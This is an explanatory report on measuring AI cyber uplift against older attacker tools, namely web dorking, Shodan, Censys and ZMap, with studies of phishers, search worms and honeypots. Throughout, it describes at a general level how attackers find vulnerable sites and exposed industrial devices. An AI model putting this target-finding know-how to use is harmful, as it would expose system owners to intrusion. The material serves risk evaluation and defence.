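# Using past search and scanning tools as baselines for AI cyber uplift

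## Uplift, baselines and the stages of an attack

Cyber uplift is the difference between what a person or group can do to other people's computer systems with an AI system and what they can do without one. AI companies and government institutes try to estimate it because it bears on whether a model is safe to release. Long before chatbots, people who break into computers could use web search engines to find badly secured sites, use scanners to see what a machine was running, and get exploits (code or procedures that take advantage of software flaws) from public collections, so an AI model that only does what those tools already did adds little uplift.

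Uplift is the result with AI minus the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly, because the same person cannot attack the same system for the first time both with and without AI. Researchers have to estimate it, ideally with a randomised controlled trial. They randomly assign people to work with or without the AI, set both groups the same tasks and compare the results. The group without the AI is the control group, and it may still have a search engine or a full set of hacking tools.

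Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the think tank RAND has used it for any gain in human performance from AI access, while the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tied it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the word, but has used it for changes in performance between versions of a model, with no human involved. Uplift can also be zero or negative, even though the word implies a gain, because AI can fail to help people or make them perform worse.

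### Compared with what?

Marginal risk applies the same subtraction to society. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define it for AI models that anyone can download as the extent to which such models add to the risk of deliberate misuse, beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from scam emails to biological weapons, and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. Their February 2024 finding that open models added little to the automated search for software flaws is now out of date, but their criticism about missing comparisons has held up better. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (November 2026) wrote in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most evaluations still fail to measure models systematically against existing tools and other models.

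Studies that compare a model with existing technologies still have to choose which technologies to use as the baseline. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes "differential harm" as the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technologies, and it tests against other language models, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. This is a sensible way to find out whether releasing another model matters, but it cannot show how much any of these models adds beyond a search engine.

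Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials, and they separate two ideas that often go under one name. A control condition belongs to a single study: it is the comparison group that lets researchers say the AI caused the difference. A baseline is a reference point for putting results from different studies, or different years, side by side. A trial might give its control group web search and nothing else, for example, and a policymaker might then judge the result against what attackers could do in 2022. The web search is the control condition and 2022 is the baseline. (Some writers also use "baseline" for a measurement of the participants before they get the AI. That is no substitute for a control group, since people may improve through practice alone.)

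Baselines cause problems because they change over time. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem, because a large total change can pass unnoticed if the reference point rises a little each year. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even when each release looks acceptable on its own. For example, if each release is 1.25 times as useful to attackers as the one before, usefulness almost doubles after three releases.

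Estimates of AI uplift depend heavily on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose that people using an AI model break into a test system 30% of the time. Other people try the same system with no tools, with web search, or with web search plus a scanner and an attack framework (software that packages many exploits for easy use).

| What the comparison group has (all figures invented) | Its success rate | Success rate with AI | Uplift in percentage points | Uplift as a ratio |
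|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 2% | 30% | 28 | 15 times |
| Web search | 10% | 30% | 20 | 3 times |
| Web search, scanner and attack framework | 24% | 30% | 6 | 1.25 times |

The AI performs equally well in every row, so "fifteen times more successful" and "a quarter more successful" would both be accurate headlines. Which row matters depends on the attacker one is worried about. The bottom row fits a working criminal who already has the full toolkit. Web search is probably the fairer comparison for a curious teenager who has never heard of an attack framework. The top row describes almost nobody, since nearly everyone who can use a chatbot also has a search engine.

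If the AI in this example works by running the scanner and the attack framework itself, the 20-point gain over web search is partly due to those older tools. Some of the gain may still be due to the AI, if the users could not have worked the tools alone, but the middle row does not separate the two contributions.

Uplift can also look large or small depending on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is a tenfold uplift but less than one percentage point. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that states and similarly equipped groups may gain less from AI in relative terms because they start from a high level, but that a modest gain could mean more in absolute terms when backed by specialist staff and advanced laboratories. The argument concerns biological weapons but does not depend on biology. It is a good reason to publish both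 success rates, so that readers can calculate the ratio themselves. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also offers a fill-in sentence for reporting results, with slots for the population, the kind of AI access, the size of the change, the outcome, the counterfactual and the period. A claim that does not fit this sentence is probably broader than the study can support.

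### The stages of an intrusion

A single success rate doesn't show where in the attack the AI was useful. Security specialists have long divided intrusions into stages. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, draws on two standard schemes. The defence company Lockheed Martin's chain has seven stages, from reconnaissance to carrying out the attacker's goal. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of how real attackers behave, is more detailed and groups their methods under 14 aims. Five simple stages are enough to show where the older tools fit.

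1. **Find a target.** Web search engines can turn up exposed sites through their advanced operators (a practice known as dorking or Google hacking), and device search engines such as Shodan and Censys do the same for machines connected to the internet.
2. **Identify a weakness.** A scanner shows which services a machine is running, and the attacker can check those against public lists of known flaws.
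3. **Obtain a working exploit.** Exploit databases such as Exploit-DB hold ready-made exploits for many published flaws.
4. **Get in.** Attack frameworks such as Metasploit package exploits so that the user does not have to write the code.
5. **Reach the goal.** Attack frameworks also include tools for use after entry, though stealing the right data or shutting down the right machine leans more on the intruder's own skill.

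Tools and attacks fit these stages only loosely. Some tools serve several stages, and some attackers skip stages. For example, someone who has bought a stolen password may not need an exploit.

Still, an attacker usually has to get through every stage that the attack does involve, and this has a large effect on uplift. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, build models of nine kinds of attack on this assumption. For an attack with *n* steps they write the chance of overall success as a product:

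P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step *n*, given all the earlier steps)

The formula does not need the steps to be independent, because each step's chance of success is already conditional on the earlier steps working. It does treat every step as either a pass or a fail. Attackers sometimes partly succeed, but the paper uses this simplification as a first approximation.

In a second invented example, an attacker has already chosen a target, which leaves four stages. The attacker has a 0.9 chance of identifying a weakness, then a 0.2 chance of obtaining a working exploit, a 0.5 chance of getting in and a 0.4 chance of reaching the goal.

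0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.036, or 3.6%

If an AI enabled this attacker to identify a weakness every time, the first number would become 1.0 and the total would rise slightly, to 4%. If the AI instead gave no help with finding weaknesses but raised the chance of obtaining a working exploit from 0.2 to 0.6, the total would be 10.8%, three times what it was without AI.

Multiplying the success rate of any one stage by some factor multiplies that of the whole attack by the same factor, and a stage that nearly always works has almost no room to improve. Raising a stage's success rate from 0.9 to 1 increases the total by only a ninth, while raising one from 0.2 to 1 multiplies it by five. Murray and colleagues used this kind of shortcut to reduce their experts' workload, by not asking for new estimates of steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI.

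Where search engines and scanners have already made the early stages of an attack easy, an AI that excels only at those stages can barely raise the success rate. To raise it substantially, the AI has to make a bottleneck easier to get through. Rodriguez and colleagues describe a bottleneck as a stage where the attacker faces significant hurdles and the defender has a better chance to disrupt the attack.

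Phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into handing over passwords or money, may be a real case of AI improving the wrong stage. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, looked for a jump in phishing after the November 2022 release of ChatGPT, which could write fluent emails for almost nothing. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts attacks, saw a sudden drop in phishing after March 2023 and attributed it to the closure of Freenom, a provider of free web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda reason that if losing free domains hurts phishers that much, writing the email was probably never the hard part. They admit that criminals may have been slow to adopt the new tools. The figures also predate the much stronger models of 2026, so they don't show how much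 those models help phishers.

### Measures other than the success rate

Everything so far has counted successes per attempt, which is the easiest thing to score in a test, but attackers care about other things too. Rodriguez and colleagues define the cost of each stage by the time, labour and knowledge it requires and how easily the attacker can repeat it across many targets. They distinguish "capability uplift", where AI boosts skills and lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", where attacks become faster and more numerous.

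An AI that only speeds up an attacker can do as much damage as one that makes the attacker more skilled. The invented attacker from earlier, with a 3.6% chance of success, can expect 3.6 break-ins against 100 similar targets. An AI that triples the success rate raises that to 10.8. An AI that leaves the success rate unchanged but cuts the work per target by two thirds has the same effect, because the attacker can then try 300 targets in the same time. A trial that gave each participant one target and recorded only whether they got in would show a threefold uplift for the first AI and none for the second.

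Murray and colleagues sometimes set the success rate of reconnaissance at 100%, reasoning that an attack cannot start without it, and count failures there as fewer attempts per attacker. A tool that only finds more victims then changes the number of attacks but not the success rate of each one. This matters a good deal for search and scanning tools, because their main benefit to an attacker may well be more targets.

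Their paper defines three kinds of uplift, each measured against a world where attackers make no significant use of AI. "Efficacy uplift" is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. "Volume uplift" is the same ratio for the number of attacks per year. That number is the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes, so it includes attacks by newcomers whom AI has made capable. "Target uplift" is the ability to go after larger, richer or better-defended victims, and has no simple formula.

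The three measures can change by different amounts. In a data-theft scenario where attackers at the second-lowest of five skill levels buy stolen passwords, the model shows no gain in efficacy from the AI of autumn 2025, but one of the two largest gains in volume. In the scenarios about sabotage of infrastructure, better AI draws more attackers towards large facilities relative to small ones, while successful attacks on the large facilities rise by less. The sizes of these effects are not reliable, because Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and most of the estimates behind them came from a language model playing the part of cybersecurity experts. But the example of the attacker with 300 targets shows, without any such estimates, that the measures can differ.

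## Web search engines as a way to find weak sites

Attackers were using ordinary web search to find victims two decades before ChatGPT. They use this technique, known as dorking, mostly in the first stage of an attack.

A search engine's crawler visits web pages and stores their text, titles and addresses in an index. Many pages show which software the site runs, often because the software prints its name and version number on every page it produces. Search operators are terms that limit a search to one part of a page, such as the title or the web address. Someone who knows that a particular version has a flaw can use them to search for that version's characteristic wording and get a list of sites that may have the flaw. The searcher doesn't have to contact the sites to get this list, because the crawler visited them earlier, so the owners see nothing unusual.

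A site that matches a search for vulnerable software may not be vulnerable, since the owner may have fixed the flaw or the page may only discuss the software. Some searches find data that an attacker can get without an exploit, such as a file of personal data that someone left on a public server.

In August 2002 Chris Sullo added a Google search plugin to Nikto, a program that checks web servers for known problems. That December the security researcher Johnny Long began collecting searches that revealed exposed sites, which he called "googleDorks". By 2004 the collection had become the Google Hacking Database, which is now part of Exploit-DB. *Distributed Vulnerability Search* (2015), a blog post by the security company Sucuri, said that dorks were probably the most common way to find vulnerable websites and that almost every published exploit has one.

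### What the logs of hacked sites recorded

Sucuri says only "probably", and that uncertainty is typical of this subject. Moore and Clayton (2011), in *The Impact of Public Information on Phishing Attack and Defense*, complained that analysis of how attackers pick their targets had remained anecdotal. Their own study, first presented in 2009, quantified how attackers do this.

Phishers often host their fake bank pages on other people's websites, which they have broken into. Some of the hacked sites ran Webalizer, a program that produces visitor statistics, and its reports were public. At the time, when someone clicked a search result, the browser usually passed the search terms to the site, and Webalizer recorded them. Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton collected these reports for 2,486 phishing sites between June 2007 and March 2008 and sorted the search terms by hand.

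*Evil Searching*, Clayton's summary on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, reports "evil searches" on 204 machines. According to *Searching for evil, and what we find* (Clayton, 2009), visitors reached 126 of these sites by searching for software with a known flaw, 56 by searching for existing phishing pages, and 47 by searching for a "shell", a control page that an earlier intruder had installed. Some sites attracted more than one kind of search. Anyone who finds a shell with no password can upload files immediately, so in those cases the search gave the attacker a target that needed no exploit.

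A suspicious search proves little unless it happened around the time of the break-in. For 25 sites that attackers hacked twice, Moore and Clayton had been saving daily reports since the first break-in. Four of the suspicious searches came before the day of the second break-in, 20 came on the same day and one came after it. This is good evidence of a link, although the sample is small and a daily report can't show whether a search came before or after a break-in on the same day.

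Moore and Clayton estimated that searches triggered at least 18% of website compromises. This is a share of hacked sites, not of phishing sites in general. Dividing 204 by all 2,486 sites gives only 8%, but many of those sites had no recorded search terms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing sites hacked into via Google* reports that visitors had reached about half of the sites through search. Clayton's slides give that number as 1,320, but mislabel all of them as having "evil" terms, which contradicts his own breakdown. Dividing 204 by 1,320 still gives only 15%, so the 18% must come from a narrower set of logs or a further adjustment.

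Threatpost's *76% of phishing sites hosted on hacked servers*, repeating a ZDNet blogger, wrongly stated that phishers had used Google to get into the servers behind 75.8% of phishing sites. That figure was the share of phishing sites on hacked machines, regardless of how the phishers had found them. If search triggered 18% of those break-ins, it accounts for about 14% of all phishing sites.

The 18% is still a minimum for how often attackers used search. Webalizer recorded a search only if the person clicked through to the site, and many attackers didn't need to. In Dark Reading's *Phishers Enlist Google 'Dorks'*, from 2008, the phishing specialist John LaCour described bots that waited in chat rooms for instructions, ran the searches on Google, Yahoo and AOL, and pooled the results. Such searches could easily leave no trace in a visitor log.

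### Hacked again

Moore and Clayton also checked how often sites were hacked again. They counted a site as recompromised if new phishing pages appeared on it more than a week after the old ones. In 83% of these cases the new pages were in a different directory, which suggests a different intruder. Within four weeks, attackers had recompromised about 20% of the sites with incriminating searches, compared with about 10% of phishing sites generally. Within six months, the figures were nearly 50% and about 20%.

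Those headline figures exaggerate the difference. Clayton pointed out that sites that leave their visitor statistics public may be careless about other things too. His slides include a fairer comparison, restricted to those sites.

| Group of phishing sites | Hacked again within 4 weeks | Hacked again within 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| All sites | 9% | 19% |
| Readable statistics, no incriminating searches | 14% | 29% |
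| Readable statistics, incriminating searches | 19% | 48% |

The sites with incriminating searches were 2.5 times as likely as phishing sites overall to suffer another break-in within 24 weeks, but only about 1.7 times as likely as sites that also left their statistics public. Although this better comparison group removed a good part of the effect, Clayton reports that the remaining difference is statistically significant.

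The study also examined PhishTank, a public list of phishing sites that an attacker could in principle use to find servers that are easy to break into. Being listed there slightly lowered the rate of repeat break-ins. Light Blue Touchpaper's explanation is that the listing got sites cleaned up, and that this outweighed any help it gave attackers.

### What attackers typed into Bing

A search engine's own logs include people who search but never click a result, whom a website's visitor logs miss. In *Searching the Searchers with SearchAudit*, John, Yu and colleagues examined three months of sampled logs from Microsoft's Bing (February 2009, December 2009 and January 2010), with about 2 billion page views in each month.

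The researchers started with 500 known malicious queries from a hacker website and looked for them in the search logs. They then collected all other queries sent from the same internet addresses on the same day, assuming that an attacker rarely stops at one query. Software turned these queries into general patterns, which the researchers ran over the whole log to find variations. Finally, they used the results as a new starting set and repeated the process. In the February data, the first pass found 3,560 distinct queries from about 1,000 addresses, and repeating the process raised the number of addresses to almost 40,000.

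Over the three months, the researchers identified more than 4 million distinct malicious queries. Most came from December, when one group of machines inflated the count by adding a random dictionary word to each query to get fresh results. By the paper's counts, about 43% of the 17.7 million searches were for forums on which to post spam, rather than for sites to break into. All the malicious searches made up about 0.3% of the page views in the sample.

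John and colleagues reran 5,000 of the queries and got links to about 39,000 websites. Around 5% of the domains were already on blacklists for phishing or malware, a significantly higher share than for the other kinds of site they checked. They also tested 14,500 of the links for a common programming mistake that can let outsiders send commands to a site's database, and 12% failed, which would make them worth a closer look for an attacker. But the paper gives no failure rate for ordinary websites on this test, so it can't show how much better the searches were than picking sites at random.

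In about 99.9% of the malicious searches, nobody clicked on a result, because scripts were copying the list. The study's method somewhat favours automated queries, since the researchers used the absence of old browser cookies to choose their patterns. Even so, Moore and Clayton probably saw only the minority of attackers who searched by hand. Some of the queries also appeared in Bing's logs several months before anyone posted them on the hacker website, so at least some attackers didn't need that public collection to think of them.

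### Worms that used Google

A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine. Many earlier worms found victims by trying internet addresses at random, and defenders were getting better at containing them. In *Search Worms*, Provos, McClain and Wang (2006) described how worm writers turned to search engines instead. All three worked at Google, where they could see the worms' queries arrive.

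In July 2004, the MyDoom.O worm spread by email and used search engines to find more addresses. It infected about 60,000 machines in less than eight hours. At the peak, infected machines attempted more than 30,000 Google searches per second, and Google's automatic defences blocked most of the worm's queries.

Santy, a worm that surfaced on 20 December 2004, was closer to dorking. It searched Google for sites running phpBB, a popular forum program with a serious flaw, broke into them and used each one to search for more, without anyone having to open an attachment. TechNewsWorld's *Google Thwarts Santy.A Worm Amid Growing Threat* mentioned estimates of nearly 40,000 compromised sites. Provos and colleagues later counted about 4,000 internet addresses for each of the first three versions. The figures may conflict less than they seem to, since one address can host many sites.

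Google began blocking Santy's searches late on 21 December. *Google smacks down Santy worm* (Roberts, 2004) reports that, according to anti-virus companies, this halted the worm, which could not scan for targets itself. A manager at the security company Symantec, quoted in Tech Monitor's *Worm uses Google to hit thousands of PHP sites*, said Santy was definitely less severe than Slammer or Code Red, two worms that had scanned at random. The same article noted that relying on Google gave the worm a single point of failure.

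*Santy Worm Moves On* (Gray, 2004) reported that new versions were spreading through AOL and Yahoo less than a week after Google's filter appeared to stop the first. Provos and colleagues were still collecting new variants in May 2006. In their data, infections by the first version levelled off suddenly, and they thought the most likely cause was that the server from which each victim downloaded the worm had become overloaded. If so, the press gave Google's filter too much credit for stopping it.

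In their simulation of a later version, a search engine that blocked most but not all of the worm's queries helped the worm spread. Blocked machines added no traffic to the download server, so the server stayed up and the worm infected about twice as many systems.

Blocking particular queries has a more basic weakness because very different queries can return nearly the same sites. For one variant, Google's software generated a filter that caught about 75% of the bad searches and none in a sample of normal ones, but attackers could reword the search. Some variants took new queries from their operator over a chat channel while running.

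Provos and colleagues proposed filtering the results instead. The search engine would mark pages on servers known to be vulnerable when it built its index. Suppose that a search returns *n* results, of which *e* carry the mark, and that the results come from *h* different servers. The engine would treat the search as a worm's if

*e*/*n* ≥ α and *h* ≥ β

and would then remove the marked pages from the results. They suggested an α between about 0.3 and 0.7 and a β between 3 and 10. With α at 0.5 and β at 5, a search that returned 50 links from 20 servers, 30 of them to marked pages, would lose those 30 links. An attacker gains nothing by rewording the search, because the rule never looks at the words. It does require the search engine to know about the flaw beforehand, so it offers no protection against a new one.

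Searchers also became harder to spot by volume. In February 2009, more than 80% of the forum searches in the Bing data came from machines that made thousands of searches each. By January 2010, less than 20% did, and the number of machines had grown. This change is consistent with an effect of blocking, but the logs don't show whether blocking caused it.

### A government warning and a small dam

In July 2014 the US Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center circulated a bulletin about "Google dorking". In one of its examples, from October 2013, intruders compromised 35,000 websites that ran a vulnerable message board program. In another, from 2011, people used search to find, without an exploit, a file with the names and Social Security numbers of 43,000 people connected with Yale University. The bulletin recommended that organisations run the same kinds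 of search on their own sites.

Dorking became famous through the case of the Bowman Dam, a small flood-control dam in Rye, New York. In March 2016, US prosecutors announced charges against an Iranian man, Hamid Firoozi, for repeatedly accessing the dam's control system in August and September 2013. The Wall Street Journal then reported, citing people familiar with the investigation, that he had found the system by dorking. According to the prosecutors, he could read water levels and the sluice gate's status. Normally he could also have operated the gate, but workers had disconnected it for maintenance.

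This is weak evidence about search because it is a single case and the claim about dorking relies on unnamed sources. The dam's controls were reachable from the internet, a weakness that search didn't create. By 2013 an attacker could also have looked for exposed control systems with a device search engine instead of a web search engine.

### How many attacks did search cause?

Moore and Clayton's 18% has the same problem as the dam. Knowing that an attacker used search does not tell anyone what the attacker would have done without it. Suppose that search triggered a share *s* of all break-ins, and that a fraction *r* of those would have happened anyway because the attacker would have found the same site by other means. Then

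share of break-ins caused by search = *s* × (1 − *r*)

If attackers used search in 18% of break-ins, search would have caused 9% of all break-ins assuming half of those would have happened without it, and under 2% assuming nine in ten would have. None of these studies measured how many would have happened without search.

There are reasons to think attackers could already find many weak machines without search engines. Clayton notes that they had traditionally found machines by scanning. Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers* reports that criminals used networks of hijacked machines to test every address on the internet, and that an outdated PC would last less than four minutes on average before someone took it over. John and colleagues list crawling the web and probing random addresses as alternatives to search. They say attackers may prefer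 search because it is stealthier and easier than running their own crawlers, but this doesn't show that attackers needed it.

Scanning is a worse substitute for search when the targets are websites, as they were for these phishers, than when they are PCs. One address can host hundreds of sites under different names, and a scan of addresses alone may not reveal that one of them runs an old forum program. Finding that site takes something more like a crawler, and few criminals in 2008 could have matched Google's. So *r* was probably lower for obscure web software than for unpatched PCs.

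The repeat break-ins don't settle the matter, because a site that turns up in a search for flawed software usually has flawed software, and a scanner could keep finding it too. To separate the effect of search from that of the flawed software, researchers would have to compare sites running the same flawed version, some in the search index and some not. Santy comes nearest to such a test, because Google blocked its searches in the middle of the attack. The original program couldn't work without Google, but in less than a week people had written new versions that used other search engines, so even Santy doesn't show how well they would have managed with no search at all.

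Preventing a particular break-in might not have prevented a phishing site, either. A phisher rarely cares whose server hosts the fake bank page, and could have moved to another hacked machine or to one of the free hosting services that already hosted 17.4% of phishing sites. Search probably helped these attackers mainly by saving them time. An attacker who wants to get into a dam has far fewer alternative targets.

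## Search engines and scanners for internet-connected devices

Web search engines find machines that publish web pages. Many other machines, such as cameras, heating systems and pump controllers, accept connections from the internet but have no page that Google would index. Device search engines cover these too. Their operators try to contact every address on the internet and let customers search the replies. As with dorking, an attacker can use these search engines to list targets without contacting any of the targets.

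### How a device search engine works

Every machine directly reachable from the internet has a numerical address, and each address has 65,536 ports, the numbered channels on which a machine can offer services such as a website or a remote login. In *Censys*, Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) describe how their company's search engine indexes these addresses and ports.

1. **Probe.** Software sends a short message to a port at an address and waits for an answer. Censys sends about 26.5 million of these messages per second.
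2. **Record.** If something answers, the software works out what kind of service it is, completes the opening exchange and stores the reply. The reply often contains a "banner", a piece of text that gives the product's name and version.
3. **Index.** The company adds what it can infer, such as the manufacturer, the location and any published flaws in that version.
4. **Refresh.** Machines go offline or change address, so Censys checks each service again at least once a day and deletes it if it stays silent for 72 hours.
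5. **Answer queries.** Users search the index by product, place, version and so on.

Search engines and scanners for internet-connected devices take an attacker through the first stage of an intrusion, finding a target, and well into the second, identifying a weakness. As in web search, though, a version number that matches a known vulnerability doesn't prove that the machine is vulnerable.

### Shodan, ZMap and Censys

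Scanners are older than device search engines. SATAN, released in 1995, tested machines for known weaknesses, but its user had to choose which network to test. In 2009 John Matherly launched Shodan, which scanned the whole internet and let other people search the results.

ZMap, which Zakir Durumeric, Eric Wustrow and J. Alex Halderman released in 2013, is a scanner that people run themselves. Much of its speed comes from keeping no record of the probes it has sent. It still has to try every address exactly once, preferably in a scrambled order so that no single network receives a flood of probes. Repeated multiplication produces such an order without a list. For example, starting at 1, repeatedly multiplying by 3 and taking the remainder after dividing by 7 gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, which includes every number from 1 to 6 once, before returning to 1. ZMap does the same with a prime number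 slightly larger than the number of possible addresses in place of 7.

IPv4, the older and still dominant internet addressing system, has about 4.3 billion addresses. *Revealing the Black Box of Device Search Engine* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports that ZMap can probe one port on all of them in 45 minutes, and that later tools can do it in under five. At 1,000 probes per second, the same job would take about 50 days. After ZMap's release in 2013, one person with a fast connection could survey the whole IPv4 internet for a particular service in less than an hour.

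But a single scan covers only one port at one moment. Durumeric and colleagues note that under 3% of web services use the standard web port, and that repeating a 45-minute scan for every port would take more than five years. Many cloud providers also forbid scanning, and scans return a large amount of raw text. Durumeric and others started Censys in 2015 to spare researchers this work. It began with weekly ZMap scans for 11 kinds of service and now looks for about 200.

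| | Shodan | ZMap | Censys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | 2009 | 2013 | 2015 |
| What the user gets | A searchable index | A program for running scans | A searchable index |
| Who contacts the target | Shodan | The user | Censys |
| Average time to find a new machine (2024) | 76.5 hours | Depends on the user | 12.3 hours |
| Entries still correct when checked (2024) | 68% | Depends on the user | 92% |

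The last two rows come from the Censys paper, written by researchers with an obvious interest in the result. They tested discovery times with 100 honeypots, which are decoy systems that record who contacts them.

### Counting exposed industrial equipment

Device search engines became notorious for what they revealed about industrial control systems, the equipment that runs power grids, water supplies and factories. Many people in the industry believed these systems were never connected to the internet. In *Quantitatively Assessing and Visualising Industrial System Attack Surfaces*, Leverett (2011) set out to disprove this "folk myth" with Shodan. Leverett identified more than 7,500 devices in two years of Shodan's records, including heating and building management systems, meters and control servers. Leverett also mapped the devices and matched them with exploits from public databases to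 help owners decide what to fix first.

Leverett wrote that malicious actors might already be doing the same thing, but had no evidence that they were. Leverett also warned against drawing global conclusions from the data. The 7,500 devices appeared at some point over two years, so fewer may have been online at any one time, but any devices the searches missed would make the true number higher.

Project SHINE, which Bob Radvanovsky and Jake Brodsky ran from 2012 to 2014, searched Shodan for a much longer list of manufacturers and products and counted about 2.2 million devices. *Impact of the Shodan Computer Search Engine* (Bodenheim, 2014) reports that CNN had called Shodan "the scariest search engine on the Internet", and that the US Department of Homeland Security had said it gave skilled attackers easy access to fragile systems.

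The SHINE figure is nearly 300 times Leverett's, which reflects the search terms more than growth in exposure. Shodan's labelling can also inflate counts. In August 2024, Durumeric and colleagues downloaded several search engines' listings for 20 industrial protocols (the languages such equipment uses to communicate) and tried to complete an exchange with each service. Shodan reported about 216,000 devices running one kind of controller software, of which about 2,600 were real. It had applied the label to anything that used a certain port and returned two common words, as hundreds of thousands of ordinary web servers did. Across all the protocols, Shodan listed a total of about 900,000 services, of which only about 60,000 passed the check.

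About 140,000 services on Censys passed. That total may include decoys, since a good honeypot can complete an exchange like a real device. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) notes that search engines try to detect honeypots automatically but are unlikely to catch them all, which makes any estimate of exposed industrial equipment uncertain.

Some of the exposure is real. In October 2024 Censys found control screens for the water networks of 268 US towns and cities that anyone could operate without logging in. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the utilities took more than 97% of them off the internet. An attacker who found one of these screens first would have needed no exploit, much as at the Bowman Dam.

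### Whether a listing attracts attacks

A count of exposed devices doesn't show that attackers use Shodan's index. Bodenheim, a US Air Force captain, noticed this gap and expected devices to receive more traffic, including attacks aimed at industrial equipment, once Shodan listed them.

The experiment ran for 55 days and used four realistic honeypots that imitated a common make of industrial controller. Two had ordinary banners, one had a more enticing banner, and one had a banner that hid what the device was. Bodenheim counted connections, packets and distinct visitors before and after Shodan listed each honeypot, and inspected the traffic for signs of interest in the controller itself. Shodan listed all four within 19 days. Activity did not increase after the listings, and nobody launched an attack aimed at industrial equipment. Changing the banners made the devices harder to find through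 Shodan.

Four honeypots could easily miss a rare kind of attacker. All four were in the index for at least 36 days, which makes 144 days of observation in total. If targeted attacks arrive independently at a steady rate of λ per device per day, the chance of seeing none is

P(no attacks) = e^(−144λ)

This falls to 5% when λ is about 0.021, or between seven and eight attacks per device per year, so Bodenheim's result rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. But the experiment could well have missed attacks on every listed controller every two months, which would be a serious problem.

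*SIPHON* (2017) seems to show the opposite. The researchers connected a handful of real cameras and a video recorder to 39 cloud servers around the world, so that eight physical devices looked like 85. The average number of connections rose sharply in the week after Shodan listed a server, then eased. They concluded that attackers try to break into devices immediately after Shodan lists them.

This is weak evidence. The study had no unlisted servers for comparison, and an address may attract more traffic because it has been online longer. The before-and-after comparison also counted every connection to the servers, and about 97% of all connections went to a remote login port that none of the cameras used, so the surge may have had little to do with cameras.

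In *Cloud Watching*, Izhikevich, Tran and colleagues (2023) ran a better test. They compared eight control addresses with seven that search engines had previously listed and 18 that they let the engines list for the experiment. Nobody made a similar comparison for web search.

Listed services attracted more malicious traffic, but how much more varied widely by service. For websites, the previously listed addresses received 7.3 times as much malicious traffic as the controls, a statistically significant increase. (The paper's text gives this figure for listed services in general, while its table gives it for the previously listed group.) For Telnet, an old remote login service that many cheap devices still use, the significant increases were 1.6-fold and 1.8-fold.

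These ratios provide an estimate of what the studies of web search could not measure, the share of attacks that the search engine caused. If listed machines receive *R* times as much malicious traffic as unlisted ones, and the listing is the only difference between them, then

share of malicious traffic due to the listing = 1 − 1/*R*

| Service | Malicious traffic relative to controls | Share due to the listing, if nothing else differed |
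|---|---|---|
| Website, previously listed | 7.3 times | 86% |
| Telnet, smaller significant increase | 1.6 times | 38% |
| Telnet, larger significant increase | 1.8 times | 44% |

The 86% is probably too high. A search engine can list an address only if something there answers its probes, so attackers running their own scans could have found the same service then and remembered it. The newly listed addresses are a cleaner test because the researchers controlled when the engines could see them. Still, the result for the older group suggests that addresses keep drawing attackers' attention for some time after they leave an index.

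All three figures also show which targets attackers chose, not how many attacks they made. As with phishers looking for a server, the search engine may mostly redirect attacks from one victim to another, and the experiment can't separate this from an increase in the total number of attacks.

### Why the experiments disagree

The findings of Bodenheim and of Izhikevich and colleagues can both be right, probably mainly because they concern different types of device. Very many attackers look for websites and remote logins, because their tools work on any machine that has one. Few know how to attack an industrial controller, and those who do may be interested in a particular water company or power plant. A listing can attract many attackers from the first group within weeks. The second group might ignore four anonymous controllers for years, then use Shodan once to find a controller at their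 chosen target.

The studies also measured different things. One of Bodenheim's main measures was total activity, which can stay level while malicious activity grows, because most traffic to any address is routine scanning. Izhikevich and colleagues counted malicious traffic separately. They also used 33 addresses, compared with Bodenheim's four, which is still a small sample but was enough to detect large differences.

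Attackers may also have changed their habits in the nine years between the two studies. By 2018, a program called AutoSploit could pass Shodan's results to an attack framework. Durumeric and colleagues write that there was little evidence of malicious use of Censys in its first few years and that this has since changed. Their account isn't independent of *Cloud Watching*, because that experiment is part of their evidence and the two papers share authors. It still deserves some weight, because a company that sells access to such an index has no reason to exaggerate how useful it is to criminals.

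### Attackers who scanned for themselves

Leverett recounts how the Slammer worm got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio in 2003 through a consultant's connection. The worm spread by scanning random addresses, so it reached the plant without anyone searching for a target. It disabled a safety display for five hours while the plant was offline for maintenance.

Mirai is the best-known later case. In 2016 it took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, home routers and similar devices and used them to flood websites with traffic. It didn't need a device search engine, because each infected device tried addresses more or less at random, looked for Telnet, and guessed from a short list of factory-set passwords. Every newly infected device joined the search, so the attackers' scanning capacity grew with the botnet. This fits the small increases for Telnet in the table above. Izhikevich and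 colleagues found that attackers who target Telnet rely on search engines the least.

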